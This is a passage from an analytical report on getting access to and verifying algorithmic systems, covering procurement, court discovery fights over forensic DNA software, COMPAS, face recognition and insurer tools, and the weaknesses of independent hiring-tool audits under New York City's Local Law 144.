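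Many buyers lack such people. *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* summarises two workshops that the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, held with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. Some buyers could not interpret the performance figures they received, and vendors recalled procurement teams asking, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Some vendors complained that competitors picked flattering measures, and that small companies spent time answering long standard questionnaires that had little to do with their product. The group was too small to show how common these problems are, but Kim and colleagues also write that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assurance process.

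### Where buyer testing falls short

Even a competent buyer has too few cases of some kinds to measure a system's performance on them precisely. If a hospital treats five dialysis patients with sepsis in a year, it can measure the alert's sensitivity for them only to within about 43 percentage points. If their contracts let them pool results, twenty such hospitals would have 100 cases and a margin of about 10 points. Small buyers therefore benefit more than large ones from the right to share results, but have less power to insist on it.

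Vendors, like buyers, can have little bargaining power with their suppliers. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which discusses the first draft of the clause, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That draft made the company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, even though it used the supplier's model under a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. The final clause makes some allowance for this. If the supplier retires a model, the company must pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to obtain access to the replacement. The federal government accepted that limit, so a single clinic should not expect a reseller to promise more. The clinic can still sign for one year instead of five, and refuse to pay until it has finished a silent trial.

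A buyer may also have no reason to look for errors that harm someone else. In 2014, UK immigration rules required some foreigners to pass an English test, and a voice recognition system checked the recordings for people who had taken the test for someone else. According to MITRE, the government did not understand how high the system's error rate was, and poorly trained staff checked the recordings it flagged. The UK cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. A blind review of a few hundred flagged recordings could have revealed the error rate. Officials had no reason to order one, because false accusations looked to them like detected fraud, and the applicants who would have wanted one had no contract that let them demand it.

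## Getting access through the courts when a vendor refuses

The visa applicants had no contract that let them demand a test. People in their position can sometimes get a test through a court, which can order a vendor to disclose code, data or internal records without the vendor's agreement. Judges have used this power inconsistently, and usually long after the system has caused harm.

### How a judge weighs secrecy against need

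Before a trial, each side can demand evidence from the other through a process called discovery. In US federal civil cases, the evidence must be relevant, and the burden of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt. The vendor must show that the material is secret, and the other side must then show why it needs the material.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey listed four things a judge should consider when a defendant requests access to new DNA software used in a criminal case: whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the trade secret; and anything unusual about the case. The first is often the hardest to satisfy. In 2020 the same court had set aside an order to disclose the algorithms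 in a ballistics scanner because the defendant had not shown concretely why he needed them. Pickett's lawyers succeeded with a 24-page statement from a software engineer, which many defendants could not afford.

The usual compromise is a protective order, in which the judge limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Someone who breaks the order can be punished for contempt of court, not just sued as they could be for breaking an access agreement. The order can still contain terms that make testing almost impossible. Cybergenetics, which developed the software in Pickett's case, first offered an inspection under a nondisclosure agreement, and the defence replied with a draft protective order.

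| Term | Company's first offer | Defence's draft order |
|---|---|---|
| Who may look | One defence expert, supervised and on video | Anyone working on the defence who accepts the order and has no stake in a competitor |
| Notes | By hand, and surrendered afterwards | Notes and screenshots for use in the expert's report |
| Running the code | Not allowed | Any software the review needs |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breaches |

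The program had about 170,000 lines of code. Its creator, Mark Perlin, estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour, so reading all of it would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half working years. He offered this as a reason not to disclose the code, but the court took it as proof that reading with pen and paper would achieve little. The company later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but it still insisted on the $1 million penalty and $3 million of insurance. The court pointed out that the model order for patent cases in northern California, where judges handle some of the most valuable software secrets, has no such penalty and allows experts to print parts of the code.

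### Loomis and the COMPAS scores

Eric Loomis admitted two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, among other factors, in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the vendor, treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighted each factor and which population it compared him with.

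In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that he could check the information about himself that went into the scores, see the results and read Northpointe's public guide, and that studies elsewhere had found the tool reasonably accurate. But it required future reports to warn that the method was secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

A judge learns from the warning that the scores may be unreliable, but not whether they are. Checking the inputs would reveal a wrong arrest record, for instance, but not a formula that gave arrests too much weight. Wisconsin could have measured the tool's accuracy without Northpointe's trade secrets by comparing old scores with later convictions. The court instead relied partly on a study from New York, where rates of reoffending may differ.

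### The Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. Prosecutors used its results in thousands of cases. Although the vendor was a public laboratory rather than a company, it asked a federal judge to cancel a defence subpoena for the source code. In June 2016, in *United States v. Johnson*, the judge ordered the laboratory to produce the code.

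Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who later helped Pickett's defence, examined the program and found that it did not follow the method described in its published studies. It compared DNA at a set of locations on the genome, but left out any location where the variants found were so common that their frequencies added up to more than 0.97. It did this without notifying the user, and a location left out could not count in the defendant's favour. Two software experts who advised the court in Pickett's case said that this hidden function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

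The laboratory had validated FST, but there are signs that it added this function afterwards, in which case the validation studies covered an earlier version of the program. The laboratory announced that it would phase FST out. The findings do not show how many earlier results were materially wrong. Determining that would require rerunning the old samples with the function removed.

The protective order kept the code and much of what Adams had found from the public until 2017, when ProPublica, the news organisation that had investigated COMPAS, persuaded the judge to lift it. Before then, a defendant in another case could not easily have learned of a fault that might have affected his own.

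### Pickett and TrueAllele

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police recovered guns and a ski mask, but some of the DNA was too sparse or too mixed for ordinary analysis. Cybergenetics ran the data through its TrueAllele program, which linked Corey Pickett to one of the guns and the mask. TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio,

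$$LR = \frac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the defendant contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed})}.$$

A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the sample contains the defendant's DNA as they are if it contains an unrelated person's instead.

The defence asked for the source code, the development records, the lists of known bugs and the data behind the validation studies. Perlin, who was also the prosecution's expert, replied that at least ten groups had similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. He said the defence did not need it, because more than thirty studies had validated TrueAllele and anyone could test the program online. The trial judge refused the request.

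In February 2021 the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered disclosure under a protective order. It found that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and advised on the seventh, and that none of the 36 studies before it had examined whether the code carried out the method correctly. Eighteen other courts had turned down similar requests. The appeals court called their rulings a "house of cards", because many had followed a 2012 decision in which a Pennsylvania court relied on Perlin's own studies without noting his part in them.

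The decision remains unusual. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code. Judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. The rules for admitting scientific evidence made little difference to the outcome. The three orders for disclosure were among the more recent rulings, and in all three the defence could point to faults that reviewers had found in comparable software.

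### Arteaga and face recognition

In November 2019, a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey. Investigators sent security footage to the New York City police, whose face recognition system suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of photo line-ups. His lawyers asked which program the police had used, how often it made mistakes, how the analyst had edited the image and who else the search had returned. Prosecutors objected that the New York police held this information, and that the match was only a lead, which the prosecution would not present at trial.

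In June 2023, in *State v. Arteaga*, New Jersey's appeals court sided with the defence, reasoning that nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga without first seeing it. Under this reasoning, a defendant does not have to prove that evidence is useful before seeing it.

A vendor could disclose much of what Arteaga wanted with little harm to itself. An expert who knew the program's name and version could look for its results in NIST's public tests, which report error rates for each algorithm submitted. The list of candidates also reveals no code. If Arteaga had been ninth on a list of 200, a jury might have thought differently about how his photograph reached the witnesses.

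### The argument over a trade-secret privilege

Many US states recognise a trade-secret privilege, a right to keep a secret out of court unless the other side meets an extra test. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argued that courts should not apply this privilege in criminal cases. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking business information, and a defendant is very rarely a competitor. Judges can already reject irrelevant or oppressive requests and use protective orders to limit who sees the rest, as they do when companies sue each other. Adding the privilege makes defendants prove they need evidence that only the vendor has seen, and encourages vendors to claim secrecy too often.

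The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division agreed with Wexler that intellectual-property law was never meant to hide relevant evidence from a defendant in a hearing on whether the science is reliable. But it did not go as far as Wexler, because it left the privilege in place and still required Pickett to show a particular need.

Vendors reply that validation studies are enough, because a program that gives correct answers on thousands of known samples works, whatever its code looks like. The prosecution in Pickett's case also noted that forensic guidelines call for testing, not code review. This argument has some merit. The court thought testing inadequate partly because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a breath test can be checked against a blood sample. That is true of a single ratio, but a large set of ratios can be tested. A correctly calculated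 ratio averages at most 1 across people who did not contribute to a sample, so it can reach 1,000 for no more than one in 1,000 of them. An evaluator could check this limit with samples of known origin, and about 3,000 independent comparisons in which no non-contributor's ratio reached 1,000 would support it with 95% confidence. The same check for a ratio of a billion would take about three billion comparisons, so testing gives much weaker support for the enormous ratios that can impress a jury most.

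Testing can also miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples. If a fault affects one sample in 500, a study of 200 samples has a 67% chance of missing it. Someone reading the code can find the lines responsible even if the program rarely runs them.

Reviewers' findings so far give each side some support. Code review exposed a hidden function in FST that validation had missed. An independent review of the Alcotest breathalyser's code, ordered by New Jersey's highest court in 2008, also revealed significant errors. The evidence from STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is weaker than the Pickett decision first suggests. In the introduction, the court credits the disclosure of STRmix's code with exposing errors, but it later concedes that testing had detected errors first. One fault affected 60 cases in Australia, though a news report cited by the court said the original and corrected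 ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021) also disputed statements about its software in the briefs in a published reply.

Access to source code is also not always enough to validate a system. Houston's school district decided which teachers to dismiss using scores that a company called SAS calculated by a secret method. When the teachers sued, their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but could not reproduce any of the scores, because each one depended on data about every other teacher and student. The court found in 2017 that the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores, but it let SAS keep its method secret and said the proper remedy would be to overturn the policy. The district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

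The vendors' reply therefore does not hold as a general rule. A study can show how often a program errs on samples like those tested, but code review is needed to establish that the program used in court follows the published method. Letting an independent expert run the exact version used in the case, on samples the expert chose, would settle many disputes before anyone had to read 170,000 lines of code.

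### UnitedHealth's internal records

In civil cases over commercial systems, evidence of how staff used the tool may be the most useful. Patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over nH Predict, its tool for estimating recovery times. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because the insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth says they did, and that the tool only guided them.

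UnitedHealth asked to split discovery into two stages, the first covering only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The patients would at first have had no records of how often staff across the company departed from the tool's predictions, which are good evidence of whether it was only a guide. The judge refused the request in September 2025, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

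The main ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), followed on March 9. It granted, at least in part, six of the patients' seven categories of request, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) explains that the patients can ask how the tool works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement. Cofone adds that the insurer must also produce training materials, employees' performance records and documents on its internal AI review board. The judge did not order the insurer to produce the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines that the patients had requested, according to Cen and colleagues.

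That division makes sense for this claim because performance records, unlike source code, can show whether managers punished staff who overruled the tool. The patients would have a stronger case for obtaining the data and rules if they had to prove that the predictions were inaccurate.

Disclosure took time even after the court ordered it. UnitedHealth said it could not collect nearly nine years of records by March 30, and the judge gave it until April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether the insurer could add a new defence.

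### Workday and the missing bias tests

Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used it and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal court in California let most of his claim proceed, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants to join the part about age.

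Cen and colleagues describe the disclosure dispute using a letter the two sides filed. Mobley's lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to test its Candidate Skills Match feature for bias. Workday answered that the feature was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed. The lawyers pointed to Workday's fact sheet, in which the company said it had statistically tested the feature for bias. The court accepted Workday's answer. Rulings like this one may give vendors a reason not to test for bias, since a vendor that never tests has no test data to hand over.

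Workday had also done internal audits, but withheld them because its lawyers had directed the work. This is a claim of legal privilege, not trade secrecy, and a protective order does not overcome it. The court asked for further written arguments. Workday agreed to produce training data for a related model and documents describing the feature's inputs and functions.

Mobley's lawyers most need records of who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced. Training data cannot replace these records because it does not show how the software scored applicants. Workday said the records belonged to the employers, and the employers referred the lawyers back to Workday, which stores them. A judge could resolve this by ordering whichever company can extract the records to produce them with names removed.

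Cen and colleagues propose a test for such disputes. The judge first asks whether the person suing lacks the evidence to prove the claim and could prove it with the vendor's level of access. Next, the judge works out the minimum access that would reproduce the alleged harm, such as permission to send test applications to a hiring tool. The request succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \ge \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}.$$

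The vendor may then offer something less risky that serves the same purpose. This limits what a vendor can refuse, but judging requests by their ratio of benefit to risk can rule out worthwhile ones. Suppose the minimum access has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, and fuller access has a benefit of 60 and a risk of 10. The ratio falls from 10 to 6, so the fuller request fails, although it adds 50 in benefit for 9 in risk. Judges would also struggle to quantify either benefit or risk.

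### Late, expensive and sometimes sealed

A lawsuit normally begins after someone has been harmed. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents more than two years after the patients filed their complaint, and some patients had died by then. Pickett's appeal succeeded almost four years after the shooting.

Lawsuits in Michigan give an idea of the cost. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system, MiDAS, accused people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. In one of the lawsuits that followed, the state's unemployment agency estimated that just checking contractors' emails for legally privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The judge ordered production anyway, but the plaintiffs lost their expert on algorithms because their lawyers had not followed the rules for disclosing expert evidence. The only systematic measure of the error rate came from the state's auditor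 general, who reviewed over 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

Even when a court grants access, the public may learn little. Protective orders can keep findings sealed, as happened at first with FST. Cen and colleagues observe that companies have often settled once disclosure exposed clear flaws. A settlement can compensate the people who sued without informing other buyers of the same system.

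By the time an expert gets access, the evidence may also have changed or disappeared. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) that a provider's unannounced updates can stop an investigator from reproducing what a model did. They expect courts to be most reluctant to admit findings from black-box access alone. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's team spent more than 150 hours searching training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, a deletion made much of their work unusable, and each side blamed the other. That same month, nearly a year after suing, the newspaper learned that OpenAI had not been keeping all of ChatGPT's output logs. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve them.

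Anyone considering a lawsuit should therefore ask the vendor in writing, as early as possible, to keep the exact version of the system, its settings and its logs. If the vendor does not agree, they should ask the court for an order. Saving dated copies of one's own inputs and results takes little effort, and the copies may be the only record of how the old version behaved.

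## Judging the evaluator's independence and the report

Few buyers take a vendor to court. Most buyers, like most patients and job applicants, have to decide whether to trust a report that someone else wrote. Vendors tend to call such reports independent, which can mean anything from the vendor not writing the report to the vendor having no influence on it.

### Seven parts of independence

Independence is easier to check as seven separate questions.

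| Question | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Who decided, and from how many candidates | The vendor chose and gives no reason |
| Who paid? | The payer, and its share of the evaluator's income | One vendor supplies most of that income |
| Does payment or future access depend on the result? | A fixed fee and fixed payment dates | The last instalment falls due when the vendor approves the text |
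| What other business do the two have? | Consulting, investments, recent jobs | The evaluator also sells the vendor advice |
| Who set the questions? | The original list and every later change | An obvious question is missing without explanation |
| Who edited the report? | Marked removals, and who had to approve the text | Only a summary is public |
| Did the evaluator help build what it tests? | Any part in designing the product or its safeguards | The evaluator is grading its own advice |

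The answers can conflict. METR took no money for its inquiry at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove text. A hospital that pays to test its own sepsis alert has good reason to want the truth, but it may be less willing to publish a finding that it bought a bad product.

Somebody has to pay for the evaluation, so payment alone is weak evidence of bias. It matters more whether the evaluator loses anything by reporting bad news. A fixed fee removes the most direct loss, but an evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one vendor could still lose next year's contract.

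The last question in the table is easy to overlook. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later issues a favourable report on them. Even an honest firm would struggle to see the faults in its own design. Desai's example is sound, even though she heads Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, and gains if buyers become more demanding about who does this work.

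Friendships with a company's staff can influence an evaluator without showing up in any contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that such evaluators would go to Friday drinks with the staff and find their new friends hard to criticise. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. These two points conflict, because an auditor who talks to staff every day learns the most but is also the most likely to grow fond of them. Rotating evaluators every few months would limit the problem, but what they have learned would repeatedly be lost.

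### HireVue's and pymetrics' hiring tools

HireVue's software scores recorded job interviews. In January 2021 the company announced that ORCAA, the auditor it had hired, had found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue said in the same announcement that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces.

ORCAA examined one ready-made HireVue assessment for people early in their careers, but not the face analysis, which had drawn most of the public criticism. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that HireVue was using a narrow audit to vouch for much more than it covered. HireVue let people download the report if they accepted restrictions on its use. HireVue had chosen and paid ORCAA and controlled what it could say through a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether the audit was poor or HireVue had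 misdescribed a good one in its announcement.

The audit of pymetrics went deeper and disclosed more. The company's product asked applicants to play short games. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) explains that a statistical model, trained on the game results of a client's best employees, then scored how well each applicant fitted the role. The company claimed that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law under which regulators generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination.

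Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University checked this claim in 2020, with access to pymetrics' code. They concluded that the company did what it said, and published the results in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of good accountability, noting that the company gave the auditors the information they asked for and had the chance to update its system before any sanction.

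The case looks weaker when judged by the seven questions. The company paid the university for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed this, so readers can discount the findings. The auditors tested only whether the company kept its own promise about fairness, not whether people who do well at the games do well at the job. An employer would want to know that, and a rejected applicant would probably consider it part of fairness. A vendor could pass the audit with a tool that picked people at random, since random selection treats groups equally.

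If a company can fix faults before the audit is published, applicants get a better tool sooner, but readers may never learn how bad the old one was or whom it rejected. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the original fault along with the repair.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. The company advertised that the scanners used AI to pick out weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so people could walk through without stopping.

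A sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, known as NCS4, tested the scanner in 2021. The public version of its report scored the product 2.84 out of 3. A fuller private version, which the trade publication IPVM obtained and the BBC reported on in 2022, recorded that the scanner had missed large knives in 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). With so few trials, the true rate could be between about 24% and 61%, but even the lower figure would alarm a school. IPVM also reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version.

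Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a guide. This is a good reason to disclose them only to customers, in confidence, as with prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety filter. It does not justify publishing a near-perfect score that leaves out the results for knives, because a school that sees only that score may remove its metal detectors.

Evolv also said that a British government agency had tested the scanner and found it highly effective. The BBC reported in 2024 that a private company had done the testing using the agency's standards, and that the company's director said it was wrong to say they had "validated" the system. A reader could not have found this error by asking the first four of the seven questions and would have had to ask the supposed evaluator.

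In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving customers about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. The complaint cited a seven-inch knife that got past a school's scanner in October 2022 and was then used to stab a student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order forbids it to misrepresent the product's accuracy or the results of any test, and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv replied that the case concerned its past marketing language, not whether the system helps with security. The order does allow Evolv to keep selling the scanner, but schools had relied mostly on Evolv's marketing to learn what it could do.

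### What New York City's audit law requires

All three of those vendors arranged their own tests. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits for some hiring software. The law offers a natural experiment, but a rough one, because nobody measured discrimination by these tools before it took effect or in a comparable city without such a law.

Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and they must publish a summary and notify applicants. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a financial interest in either. These rules address two or three of the seven questions. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, offer it next year's contract and comment on its draft.

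The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median.

Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can miss the differences that matter. Suppose men's and women's scores have the same average, but the men's standard deviation is 20% larger. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio between those shares is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least two of the women's standard deviations above average, 4.8% of the men and 2.3% of the women qualify, a ratio of about 0.48.

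The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can use a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as they publish the figure. But publishing it could prompt a federal investigation or a lawsuit. The maximum fine for ignoring the law is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, as *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out, so an employer with a bad result may be safer breaking the audit law than obeying it.

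The law also puts the duty on employers, although vendors usually build and run the software. Neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the software's training data or inner workings, so the auditor can rarely explain why a ratio is low.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for the results. The researchers started with 568 employers, mostly ones that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They removed those with no presence near New York and drew 391 at random from the rest. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a determined applicant might.

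They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had a report.

The study cannot show that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions, so two employers can use identical software and only one of them be covered. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, may have hidden the report on its website, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York to comply.

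Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors told Groves and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low ratios before the study began, and nobody has explained why.

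Such choices can greatly distort the public record even if every auditor is fully independent. Suppose half of 100 audits contain a low ratio, and employers post 80% of the clean audits and 10% of the others. The public sees 40 clean reports and five bad ones, and concludes that 11% of tools have a problem when the true figure is 50%.

### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is closer to the Cornell result than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

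A low ratio does not prove bias either. If a tool advances exactly 20% of every group in the long run, a group of 50 applicants will still by chance fall below four-fifths of that rate about 19% of the time. Partly for this reason, the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the report.

The choice of data causes more trouble. An auditor can use records from the employer's own hiring, records pooled from several employers, or artificial "test data" if there are too few real records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that an auditor may leave out particular time periods if the report discloses this. About three quarters of the reports used real records and 16% used test data. In one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random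 scores favour no group, so the audit could not show whether the tool was biased.

Pooling data from several employers has a better justification, since a small employer may have too few applicants for a useful calculation. But a reader then cannot tell how much of the result concerns the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share underlying results. If JetBlue sets a higher passing score than the others, the shared figures may not describe its hiring.

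Many applicants also decline to give their sex or race, and 83% of the audits had such gaps. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the gaps could change the answer. If a group has $a$ known applicants, $s$ of whom advanced, and $x$ applicants did not answer, the group's true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x},$$

where the lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and failed, and the upper limit that they all belong to it and advanced. Take a tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, with 50 people of unknown sex. The reported ratio for women is 0.9. With the men's rate held fixed, it could be anything from 0.6 to 1.27.

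On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. It assumes that the missing people all come from one group, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme because that will rarely happen. When they spread the missing people across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still large enough that an auditor should not call a tool fair without mentioning the missing applicants.

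One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. A vendor wrote that its audit had made sure no biases influenced its screening. One report marked every result green, based on test data alone.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had not followed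 its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of those possible violations concerned auditors' independence. Both work at DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. All 32 companies had posted an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had posted none.

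The department relied on complaints, but few reached it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so even a perfect helpline would miss most cases.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to search for it, but it is unlikely to find such evidence without searching. The city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative.

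The department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner from the FTC, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement could produce more audits and improve those in which the auditor broke the rules. It would not stop employers from posting pooled results or counting people above the median, because the rules allow both. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law has had little effect because its scope is narrow, and warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment can protect AI companies more than the public.

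### Four remedies for conflicts of interest

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Desai wants assessors to declare their commercial relationships before the work starts and to explain how they manage conflicts. Pymetrics' auditors made such a declaration, which is why anyone can discuss their independence. But disclosure does not remove the conflict. In 2001 the energy company Enron disclosed that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $27 million for consulting and other work in the previous year, and $25 million for the audit. Few investors reacted until Enron collapsed later that year.

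Accreditation would set a minimum standard for evaluators and let somebody remove those who fall below it. An auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules also protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. This is plausible, because a buyer who cannot judge quality will often take the cheapest audit, and the careful auditor then has to cut corners or leave the market. Desai also favours accreditation where appropriate. However, both commentators belong to the trade that would gain from it, and an expensive licence could shut out the universities and non-profit groups that have produced much of the most critical work. Nor does a licence guarantee a sound audit, since Arthur Andersen was licensed when it audited Enron.

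A single licence for all evaluators may also be too broad, because someone qualified to examine a company's record-keeping may not know how to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work.

Pooled funding means that a vendor does not directly pay the evaluator who tests its product. Companies or taxpayers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. NTIA recommended that the US government provide money, staff and technical tools for independent evaluation. With an industry fund, companies may pay less, or stop paying, after a run of bad reports. Public money avoids this problem but depends on politicians, who may also have favourites.

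The fourth remedy takes the choice of evaluator away from the vendor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines it with the previous two. Congress would set up a neutral federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal rests on the premise that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This fairly describes most pre-release testing of general-purpose models, but "entirely" is too strong, since Epic did not select the Michigan researchers who tested its sepsis model.

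Good evidence from outside AI supports assigning evaluators and paying them from a pooled fund. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported suspiciously many readings just inside the legal limit. For some factories in the experiment, auditors were instead assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a common fund, and knew that another team might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed.

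AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that weaken the comparison. A second team can measure the same chimney for a modest cost, while repeating a test of a large model requires access to the model, computing power and often the vendor's consent. A vendor would also have to show trade secrets to an evaluator it had not vetted, and might fairly object to one who used to work for a competitor. The clearinghouse could let a vendor reject a candidate, with or without giving a reason, as lawyers can with jurors in many US courts.

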